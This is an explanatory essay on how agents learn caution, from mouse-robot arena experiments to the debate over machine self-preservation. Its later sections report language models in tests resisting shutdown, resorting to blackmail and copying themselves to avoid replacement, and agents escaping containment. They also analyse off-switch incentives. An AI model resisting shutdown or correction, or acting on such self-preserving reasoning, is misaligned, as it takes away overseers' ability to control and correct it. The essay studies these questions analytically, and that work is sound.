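Han and colleagues followed a procedure that Lai, Espinosa and colleagues had developed in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*. In that earlier work, eight mice spent about four days learning the arena before they met the robot, so they were not reacting to a strange place. The robot itself did not frighten mice much either. In a pilot with two mice, at least one climbed onto the moving robot when its air blasts were off. The mice's caution was a learned response to a known danger, closer to bait shyness than to neophobia.

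The pauses depended on the danger from the robot, as mice paused near the entrance 2.8 times per run while it was there and 1.2 times after the researchers had removed it. Among obstacles, the mice took more varied routes when the robot was present, and most returned to two routes along the walls once it had gone. Wall-following here looks more like a habit that danger disrupted than a sign of anxiety, which is how Han and colleagues treat it. In an arena without obstacles, though, two other mice ran along the walls when the robot appeared.

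Some of the pauses may have been for gathering information. All eight mice peeked at the robot while hiding most of their bodies behind an obstacle, much like a rat in the stretched attend posture. All eight also seemed to lure the robot towards the entrance and then run past it to the water. Lai and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and they accept that a mouse might simply freeze when it sees the robot and flee when the robot gets close.

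### The price of a capture

Han and colleagues gave the goal and a capture equal weight because they considered water and a blast of air mild stimuli. The agent gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one point for its "death". If every run ends in either a goal or a capture, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.

Such an agent has no reason to treat a capture as a disaster, but it has little reason to hurry either. Its discount factor was 0.995 per step, so seven extra steps reduce the value of a run by only about 3%. A crossing of 14 steps would be as good as one of seven if it raised the success rate from 80% to slightly over 81%. Hurrying was therefore right under the agent's scoring only if waiting hardly improved its chances. That is possible, because the robot kept searching and could find an agent that stood still. Forcing the standard agent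 to wait and measuring its success would help settle this.

The researchers first tried multiplying the penalties in the agent's store of past experiences by 200. They also tried drawing half of each training batch from bad experiences, which worked best in short tests, but their longer experiments mainly used the larger penalties. If a capture counts as −200, each extra percentage point of capture risk lowers the expected score by about 2, which is twice the value of reaching the goal.

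This change alone made the agent take more varied routes and keep closer to the walls, so at least part of its recklessness had come from the scores. It still did not wait at the entrance. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes a benchmark in a similar arena that again scores reaching the goal as +1 and being captured as −1. An agent could do well on that benchmark and still take too many risks where capture was far worse.

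### Penalising surprise

To make the agent wait, Han and colleagues tried a method from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, whose title is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". A SMiRL agent keeps a running estimate of how common each situation has been in the current episode. Its reward is:

reward = log p

where p is the estimated probability of the situation it has just reached. A situation with a probability of 0.5 earns about −0.7, while one with a probability of 0.01 earns about −4.6, so the agent learns to keep its surroundings familiar.

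Minimizing surprise works well where problems arise without the agent causing them. A SMiRL agent learned to play *Tetris* almost perfectly without any reward for the score, because an untidy board was unusual. In another game it learned to dodge fireballs. It can also accept surprise early to avoid more later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it learned to search for doors in unfamiliar positions because they led to a quiet, safe room, but only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring. In a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, a SMiRL agent may do nothing.

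Han and colleagues print the reward as −log p, and their combined formula subtracts the logarithm, whereas Berseth and colleagues add it. As printed, the reward would be 4.6 for the rare situation and 0.7 for the common one, which favors surprise. The text describes a penalty on unlikely situations, so the sign is probably a misprint. If the program followed the printed formula, the experiment tested attraction to surprise and provides little evidence about avoiding it.

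The measure of surprise also differed from the original. Han and colleagues found the probability too hard to estimate, so they used the world model's prediction error, which is the squared difference between the predicted situation and the actual one. The two measures can give different results. A robot that appears for the first time and then drives steadily towards the agent is an unusual sight, but its movements soon become easy to predict, so a penalty on prediction error would fall even as the danger grew.

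The surprise penalty did not make the agent wait. It also seemed to cancel much of the change in routes that the heavier capture penalty had produced. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the surprise penalty discouraged every unexpected change equally, including useful moves from danger to safety.

A penalty on surprise could also discourage an agent from looking for the robot. An agent that peeks round an obstacle may get an unexpected view of the robot, and the penalty applies even if that view helps the agent choose a safe route. An agent that never looks avoids this penalty but does not know where the robot is. Lai's mice tolerated such surprises and sometimes seemed to seek them out.

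### Penalising variation between actions

The repair that did produce waiting used the agent's estimates of what each possible action was worth. Han and colleagues noticed that these values spread out sharply when the robot appeared or came closer. They therefore lowered the value of any situation where the spread was wide:

target = reward + γ × (value of the chosen next action − α × variance of the values)

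Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers combined this rule with the heavier penalties for captures. The new agent waited at the start in 32.4% of runs, and its average run lengthened to about 14 steps, close to the mice's average.

Han and colleagues describe the spread as a measure of the agent's uncertainty. But differences in value between actions show how much the choice matters, and an agent can be quite certain about that. In the invented example below, two value networks each rate a move left and a move right.

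| Situation | First network (left, right) | Second network (left, right) | Variance between actions | Variance between networks | Variance of all four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known danger on the left | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar place | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Known safe place | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the unfamiliar place, the two networks' estimates of the danger disagree completely, but each network gives both moves the same score. A penalty based only on variance between actions would therefore be zero where the agent has the least information. It would also penalize a place that offered one excellent move and several harmless ones.

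Han and colleagues' program mixed two kinds of variance. It rated 400 actions with five networks and took the variance of all 2,000 values together, as in the last column. Its penalty could therefore respond to both ignorance and the importance of the choice. The results do not show which of these made the agent wait, but separate trials with each kind of variance would.

The penalty could also reach 100 or 200 points, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal, because the researchers capped the variance at 1,000 and set α to 0.1 or 0.2. Higher values of α tended to make the agent too cautious and lower ones could leave it reckless. Han and colleagues report that training was unstable and that cautious behaviour appeared only under particular settings. They call the method a proof of concept.

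### Resemblance and safety

The modified agent's overlap with the places the mice visited was 86.1%, compared with 20.9% for the standard agent. Han and colleagues point out that this measure covers only where the mice and the agent went, not how often they went there or what they did. It may therefore reflect wandering as much as caution. If overlap is the area both visited divided by the area either visited, an agent that wandered over the entire arena would score 77%, because the mice covered 77% of it.

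The choice of data may also have helped. Han and colleagues warn that averaging several training runs can make agents look more exploratory than any single agent is, and they chose single best models for their density plots. But for the comparison with mice, they collected runs from two modified agents with different penalties. If each agent preferred different routes, the two together would cover more of the arena than either did alone.

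Han and colleagues do not report how often the modified agent reached the goal without being caught, so its closer resemblance to mice is not evidence that it was safer. Waiting could lower the risk of capture by letting the agent see where the robot is, or raise it by giving the robot more time to find the agent. A designer would need the success rate and the number of captures to know which effect was larger.

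The researchers also copied the mice more directly, by training agents on recordings of them. Implicit Q-learning reproduced both the routes and the waits, while two other methods reproduced only the routes. An agent trained this way has learned when mice pause in one arena, so it might pause at the wrong moments in a different one, especially if the danger there did not behave like the robot.

### Cautious words and reckless moves

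Han and colleagues also let the language model GPT-4 control the simulated mouse. At each step, the model received a picture and a written description, then replied with one move and a line explaining its strategy. It wrote that it was moving cautiously and staying alert to the unseen predator, but it entered the arena without stopping to look. It began evading the robot once it saw it.

The model's cautious wording is weak evidence of what guided its moves. The researchers meant the instructions to be neutral, but their example reply mentioned avoiding places where the predator might be, so the model may have imitated it. The instructions asked for a move each time and did not mention waiting. The researchers ran only a few trials because of the cost and reported no success rate.

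A later experiment found more caution in a different language model. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), agents based on Llama 3.3 chose among nine places to look for food. Places with more food also carried a higher risk of attack, which the agents had to learn from experience. In the last 60 of 120 solo rounds, a predator caught the agents 23.8% of the time, compared with 32.7% for 764 people. The agents also collected slightly more reward.

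That caution changed easily when the researchers gave agents a description of their attitude to risk. The capture rate was 14.5% for agents described as risk-averse and 58.1% for those described as risk-seeking. Okada and colleagues also warn against relying on such agents' self-reports. In rounds with a partner, the agents' judgements of who was responsible for an outcome had little connection with how far they compromised.

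The two tasks differ too much to show which model is more cautious in general. Picking one of nine places from a description requires no steering, and 60 rounds of practice had made the predators familiar before the measurements began. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

### Caution without prior harm

The agents in the mouse arena learned caution from being caught. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues trained agents that became careful in unfamiliar situations where nothing had yet gone wrong. In their simplest task, an agent saw handwritten digits and chose from 11 actions. Ten of the actions each named a digit, with a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 for a wrong one. The eleventh asked for help and always earned a reward of 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent saw pictures of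 clothing.

An ordinary agent asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures, because it treated a boot or a shirt as a strange digit and guessed. The cautious agent used many neural networks that had learned from the same digits but started from different random settings. Their predictions were similar for familiar digits and for the reward for help, but differed for clothing. The most cautious version of the agent repeatedly drew 20 networks and adjusted its choices to raise the lowest reward that any of them predicted. This resembles conditional value at risk, except that the bad cases come from differences between the networks' reward predictions and not from chance.

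Suppose three networks estimate that calling a boot a "7" will earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0. An ordinary agent uses the average, 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 it would earn by asking for help, so it guesses. A cautious agent uses the lowest estimate, 0, so it asks for help. When the cautious agent handled clothing pictures one at a time, it asked for help with 89% of them. It asked for help with only 2% of new pictures of digits, which were familiar to it.

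The result depends on how the agent applies its pessimism. When it had to find one policy for the whole set of clothing pictures, it asked for help with at most 29% of them. In that case, the most pessimistic network was the one with the lowest average estimate, and it could still favour guessing on many individual pictures. The agent also did worse with letters than with clothing, asking for help 68% of the time. It guessed mostly on letters that look like digits, such as *o* and *s*. The networks can agree and still be wrong when something new closely resembles something familiar.

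Nobody had labelled the help action as safe. In a harder version, asking for help was useful only when a signal showed that help was available, and was otherwise the worst choice. The agent asked when the signal was on and chose low-stakes guesses when it was off. But agents trained on 1% of the digits showed no extra caution, because they had not seen enough to learn that the reward for help was constant and that asking was therefore safe.

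Mohammedalamen and colleagues then tested a simulated driver. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the driver was penalized for hitting them. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the ordinary driver almost always kept to full speed, while the more cautious drivers slowed down and hit fewer of them. Some of the networks predicted similar penalties on the road, and the cautious drivers took those predictions into account. Because the drivers had already been penalized for hitting obstacles, this is a weaker example of caution without prior harm than asking for help with a boot.

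The method deals only with uncertainty about rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues begin with the example of a self-driving car driving in snow for the first time. Snow makes a road look strange and also makes tyres slip, but their agent has to know in advance how its actions will move the car. Their program also works only in small environments, where it can calculate the value of every situation exactly.

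Another approach lets the agent have its early accidents in simulation, where they do no damage. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes a method that first trains an agent in several simulated environments without regard for safety. The agent then adapts cautiously to an unfamiliar environment where mistakes matter. The designer still has to decide which simulated accidents will prepare the agent for the real environment.

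Caution can also be inherited. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation (*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, 2025), agents inherited rewards for what they saw and learned from those rewards during their lives. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, so an individual could learn to keep away without first being attacked. More capable predators led to stronger fear. Even in deadly surroundings, though, prey sometimes evolved a positive reward for seeing predators.

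## Whether caution should rest on self-preservation (2008 to 2026)

The simulated prey that inherited a fear of predators and the agents that learned to avoid capture were both cautious on their own behalf. Some researchers think a machine needs a stake in its own survival before it can care about anything else. Others think such a stake would be dangerous because it would give the machine a reason to resist being switched off. Both sides have to deal with the fact that self-preservation can be a means to some other goal as well as a goal in itself, so it may appear even if nobody designed the machine to have it.

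### The case for machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation, as living things do. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature within a range that supports life. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well that regulation is going.

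Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a robot has no need for signals that something is wrong if its owners keep it powered, cool and in good repair. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials that contain sensors, so that a cut would threaten the robot, which could detect and repair the damage. They suspect that such a robot might find its own solutions to new problems instead of depending on responses programmed in advance, as ordinary robots do.

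This is the most attractive part of the proposal for anyone who wants a machine to be careful with unfamiliar things. A designer who lists dangers will leave some out. An agent that monitors its own condition can notice when an unlisted danger is damaging it, much as a rat that falls ill after eating a new food can refuse it the next time. *Need is All You Need* (2022) applied the idea to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The inputs could affect the classifier itself, and the researchers wanted to know whether this would help it adapt when the rules changed.

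Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, make a fuller argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They start from the facts that the physical world can damage an agent's sensors, limbs and control system, and that an agent that does nothing to maintain itself will drift towards a state it cannot recover from. They argue that to last, an agent has to keep its options open, which requires a good understanding of causes and effects. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so it also has a reason to look after them.

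They expect such an agent to be wary of drastic acts, such as smashing a glass jar instead of taking off the lid, which is easy to undo. An agent that had learned this from its own losses should turn down gambles that offer a high reward but can't be undone. They think rules from outside would not give it the same motive, because nothing that happened would matter to the agent itself.

The argument requires a machine that cannot start again. Christov-Moore and colleagues do not count an agent as mortal if it recovers through an outside reset, but people routinely restore software from copies. To give a program something to lose, its designer would have to do without backups or keep the program from relying on them, which is an odd requirement for an engineer who wants a reliable system.

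### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether self-regulating agents would look after each other. In their simplest simulation, an agent called the Possessor had food and another, the Partner, had none. Each agent's energy was either High or Low and tended to run down. At each step the Possessor could eat, which restored its own energy, or pass the food, which restored the Partner's. The run ended if either agent stayed at Low for ten steps in a row.

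The researchers gave the Possessor a drive, D, which measured how far it was from the state it needed. D was 0.05 at High and 3.0 at Low, and the agent earned a reward whenever D fell. In some versions, they linked the two agents:

D = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

When only the Partner was hungry, the linked Possessor had a drive of about 1.55, and passing the food could bring it down to 0.08. An unlinked Possessor had a drive of 0.05 whether the Partner was hungry or not.

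The Possessor learned to share only when the researchers linked the drives. Showing it the Partner's energy level without the link had almost no effect. It rarely passed food, and the runs stayed short. With the link alone, it passed food often because it could not see whether the Partner needed any. With both, it passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man also found that the link was necessary in two more complicated simulations, including one in which either agent could have an accident and then need the other to feed it.

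This result bears on a condition Man and Damasio attached to their proposal. According to Science News, they thought a robot with feelings would not be dangerous if it could also know about the feelings of others. Such knowledge was not enough for the Possessor. Man and Damasio also described a stronger condition, an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and other people's, and that condition did work.

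But the link works by adding a term to a formula, and the agent's own needs may contribute nothing to the sharing. None of the four versions of the food-sharing test included a Possessor driven only by the Partner's hunger. Such an agent would presumably have shared too, and if so, a designer could build an agent that cares for others without giving it a drive for self-preservation.

The experiment is also a weak test of how mortality affects behaviour. The reward depended on changes in D, so a Possessor that stayed at High earned nothing more by continuing and lost almost nothing when the Partner's hunger ended the run. An agent that stood to lose more reward might have fed its partner even without any link.

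Linking a robot to people would be harder. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to read each other's expressions by studying their own, which worked because both agents produced expressions by the same rules. Robots and people don't share such rules, so a robot cannot learn what a person's wince means by monitoring its own battery. The designer would also have to choose how much weight the robot gives a person's needs relative to its own. At a weight of 0.5, the Possessor's own hunger counts twice as much as the Partner's, so the Possessor feeds itself first when both are hungry.

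### Harm that leaves the agent unharmed

Caution based on self-preservation protects other people only from things that also threaten the agent. A self-driving car designed only to avoid damage to itself would brake for a lorry, but might hit a cyclist to avoid a wall. A program is not damaged when it deletes the only copy of somebody's work or publishes their medical records.

A stake in survival can also turn the agent's caution against the people in charge of it. Christov-Moore and colleagues want their agents to maximise empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, we can write it as:

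empowerment = log₂(number of different situations the agent can reach)

An agent that can reach eight situations has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment. An agent in a state it can never leave has 0 bits, and so does one switched off for good, so by this measure shutdown is as bad as destruction. Operators who restricted the first agent's permissions until it could reach only two situations would cut its empowerment from 3 bits to 1. Retraining might leave its empowerment unchanged but could threaten its identity, and the drive that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe includes the tendency of living systems to maintain their identity.

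They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They cite no experiment for either claim. Shared vulnerability has not stopped humans from fighting one another over the means of survival.

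A machine can also maintain itself without valuing its own existence. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which restores its own homeostasis by returning to its charger. Recharging keeps the Roomba working but doesn't require it to resist being turned off.

### Survival as a means to other goals

Leaving out a survival drive may not prevent the problem. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that such a system will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals, so it has a reason to keep existing whatever those goals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a general version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which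 holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal.

In a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 5%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.95 and pressing the button is worth 1. Even without fear or a survival instinct, the robot will press the button however small the chance is, because its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the person.

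The exchange had begun with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Because AI systems did not go through natural selection, they said, their intelligence is separate from survival and can serve whatever goals people set. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) has since made a related case against expecting AI to have a humanlike drive to survive. In a discussion at Human Progress, a reply to a reader objects that octopuses, ants and parents are poor guides to machines, because survival and reproduction were the "scoreboard" in their evolution.

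This answers the claim that machines must have an animal's instinct, but Russell's robot has no instinct. LeCun had several replies to him:

- The robot's interest in its own survival ends once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be foolish to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, or without a way to add more later.
- Intermediate goals drive behaviour much more weakly than goals that are built in.

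LeCun's first reply works for a single errand but not for a standing order to keep the office supplied with coffee. His second may well be right about the coffee robot, since a large penalty for disabling people would change its choice. Russell doubted that designers could list every such penalty. He took LeCun's remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks as proof that a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Zador added that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation. If pressing the button carried a 10% chance of failure, it would be worth only 0.9 and the robot would leave the person alone, but it would be safe only as long as people could punish it.

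LeCun's third reply implies that adding self-preservation as a goal could make matters worse, even if some self-preservation arises anyway. If an agent values survival only as a means, survival is worth only what it adds to the chance of achieving the goal. If a second robot would fetch the coffee 90% of the time, the first robot's survival adds at most 0.1 to that chance, and the first robot should accept being switched off to avoid anything it rates as worse than losing that 0.1. There is no such limit on how much an agent may value survival for its own sake.

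LeCun has kept to the view that designers should control an AI system through its objectives. Crest Africa reports that he proposes hardwiring AI systems to act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his description of a module in which designers could hardwire basic drives, including one for a full energy supply. Such a drive would give the machine a small stake in its own upkeep, so its priority relative to the guardrails would matter.

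### Leaving the off switch to a person

Russell also co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which describes a different basis for caution, a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants. The robot can act without giving the person a chance to switch it off, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot wants only what the person wants, and believes that an act is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. If the person knows which is true and decides accordingly, the robot's options are worth:

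acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

stopping = 0

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person will block the act exactly when it would do harm. The robot lets the person switch it off because it expects the person's decision to be better than its own.

If the robot also loses k units whenever it is off, deferring is worth 6 − 0.4k, because it leads to shutdown 40% of the time. Once k exceeds 20, that is less than the −2 the robot expects from acting without asking, so it does better by acting. It would lose the full k by switching itself off. If it could instead drop the plan and stay on, at a value of 0, it would prefer that to asking once k exceeded 15. The person would then be safe from the harm, but would not get the benefit or hear about the plan.

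The threshold of 20 does not depend on the probabilities. If q is the probability that the act is harmful, then:

deferring − acting = q × (20 − k)

The robot asks only when the harm the person could prevent is greater than its own loss from being off. A robot with a k of 20 would therefore still ask about disasters but go ahead with anything less harmful. This is the most direct objection to basing caution on self-preservation, because the same k that makes the robot protect itself also makes it less willing to leave a decision to somebody else.

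Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result depends mainly on the robot being uncertain about what the person wants and the person being fairly rational. Suppose the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether the act is good or bad. With the original probabilities and k back at 0, deferring is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than stopping if the person is wrong less than 43% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the act is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot defers only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time. If the robot's confidence is misplaced, it will overrule people when they most need to stop it.

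Even with a perfect judge, the confident robot gains only 0.2 by asking, so it would not ask if waiting for an answer lost it more than that. The example also assumes that the robot cannot influence the answer, for instance by describing its plan in a flattering way.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the mathematical forms the original analysis gave to the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes are typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the robot's incentive easier to calculate, but the robot still has to know roughly how reliable the person is.

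An emergency stop should work even when the robot is sure that the person is mistaken, and uncertainty alone cannot ensure this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore treats shutdown as an instruction whose value does not depend on the task. The agent should obey the instruction, neither block it nor bring it about, and otherwise do its work well. An agent might bring about its own shutdown if a designer tried to make shutdown attractive. If the robot in the example gained b units from being off, deferring would be worth 6 + 0.4b and switching itself off would be worth b. Once b exceeded 10, the robot would switch itself off and never propose anything.

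### Signs of self-preservation in language models

For several years this dispute concerned hypothetical robots, but researchers have since reported self-preserving behaviour in language models under test. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* summarises three findings. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that leading models sometimes ignored clear instructions to turn off. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, found that its own model and others sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's models would try to copy themselves elsewhere to avoid being replaced.

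*Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, by chorrocks, reports that some models in Anthropic's June 2025 study resorted to blackmail at rates of up to 96%. Researchers designed the simulated situations to put models under pressure, so these rates are not estimates of how often models resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

Palisade interprets its results as evidence that models are developing "survival drives". chorrocks prefers to explain the behaviour as imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes much science fiction about machines that refuse to die, and a model in a similar scene may continue the familiar story. Futurism also thinks the models are probably repeating patterns from their training data, and adds that they are poor at following instructions.

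The models may also have been pursuing the task they had been given. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had cited when he said that such systems "want to survive like we do". The researchers had told the chatbot to advance a goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and shutdown would have ended that work. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will see the need to make survival one of them. This is Omohundro's argument, and it supports the claim that a model may protect itself as a means to a goal, but not that it wants to survive as people do.

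Yoshua Bengio combines two of these explanations. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that the test results point to an implicit drive for self-preservation. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026 after months of incidents in which AI agents escaped containment and launched cyber attacks, explains how such a drive could arise. Bengio argues that staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal, so the drive can arise even though nobody gives the system a goal of survival. Imitating human writing, in which self-preservation is a pervasive theme, may strengthen the tendency. He adds that words such as "seek" are shorthand, as when we say that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require the systems to have experiences.

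His account weakens the reply that machines never went through natural selection. In reinforcement learning, an agent that stops halfway through a task usually earns less reward than one that finishes. Training could therefore favour staying in operation even though it rewards task completion rather than survival. However, many of the 2026 incidents involved cheating on tasks or attacking other systems, which an agent might do with no interest in its own survival.

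Experiments could help separate the explanations. If a model protects itself only as a means to a task, it should stop resisting when it learns that its replacement will finish the task equally well. If it is imitating stories, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles one. A drive in the stronger sense should persist even when no task is at stake and the situation doesn't resemble a story. A single model might show all three patterns to some degree. Its developers may also have trained it to accept shutdown, which would hide any earlier tendencies.

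An operator whose system will not turn off has the same immediate problem under any of these explanations, but the remedies differ. Bengio wants to change how the most advanced models are trained, and insists that people must be able to shut them down. In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but says this is because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Unlike Bengio, he would give AI systems goals and build them so that they could do nothing except pursue those goals within guardrails.

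### Other costs in place of death

Shen and Dayan's agent was cautious in order to avoid death, but a designer could choose a different loss for an agent to avoid. The table compares death with three alternatives.

| Cost the agent avoids | Example it would catch | Example it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own destruction | Driving into a wall | Deleting somebody's only copy of a file |
| Irreversible change | Deleting somebody's only copy of a file | Overcharging thousands of customers, who later get refunds |
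| Harm to others | Driving at a cyclist | A kind of harm that nobody described to the agent |
| Loss of human control | Disabling a monitoring system | A harmful order that its user gives deliberately |

Irreversibility is a useful criterion for caution in unfamiliar situations because an agent may be able to tell that it cannot undo an action before it knows who would be hurt. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure irreversibility by the time and energy needed to reverse a change. An agent could use that measure without having any stake in its own survival. But sending an ordinary email and cooking an egg are also irreversible, so the agent needs some idea of which irreversible changes matter. Waiting can have irreversible effects too. A medical program that delays an alert because it is unsure may allow a patient to deteriorate beyond recovery.

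Basing caution on harm to others comes closest to what most designers want, but the agent has to recognise that harm. A classifier trained on past accidents may fail to detect a new kind of accident, and linking the agent to people's distress can lead it to act wrongly. For example, the linked Possessor that could not see its Partner's hunger supplied too much food. An agent penalised whenever people were upset might hide bad news from them, or stop them from taking risks they had freely chosen.

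Keeping people in control helps with mistakes that neither they nor the agent foresaw, because somebody can still step in. It offers no protection when the person in control is careless, malicious or unaware of what the agent is doing. An agent that valued human control too highly might also ask permission so often that people approved its requests without reading them.

A designer could penalise all three, but if the penalties were simply subtracted from the reward, a large enough reward would outweigh them, as the reviewer of Mahajan's model pointed out about fear. Non-Archimedean utilities, named in the title of the 2025 shutdown paper, avoid this because no amount of one kind of value can make up for a loss of another. For example, an agent could first compare its options by the risk of losing human control, and consider the task's benefits only if those risks were equal.

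If that agent followed its rule literally, it would give up any benefit to reduce the risk by one in a billion, and it might never do anything useful. The designer could let it ignore risks below 0.1%, but a thousand acts with independent risks just under that limit would together carry a risk of about 63%. The agent would therefore need to keep a running total of the risk it has taken, as well as checking each act.
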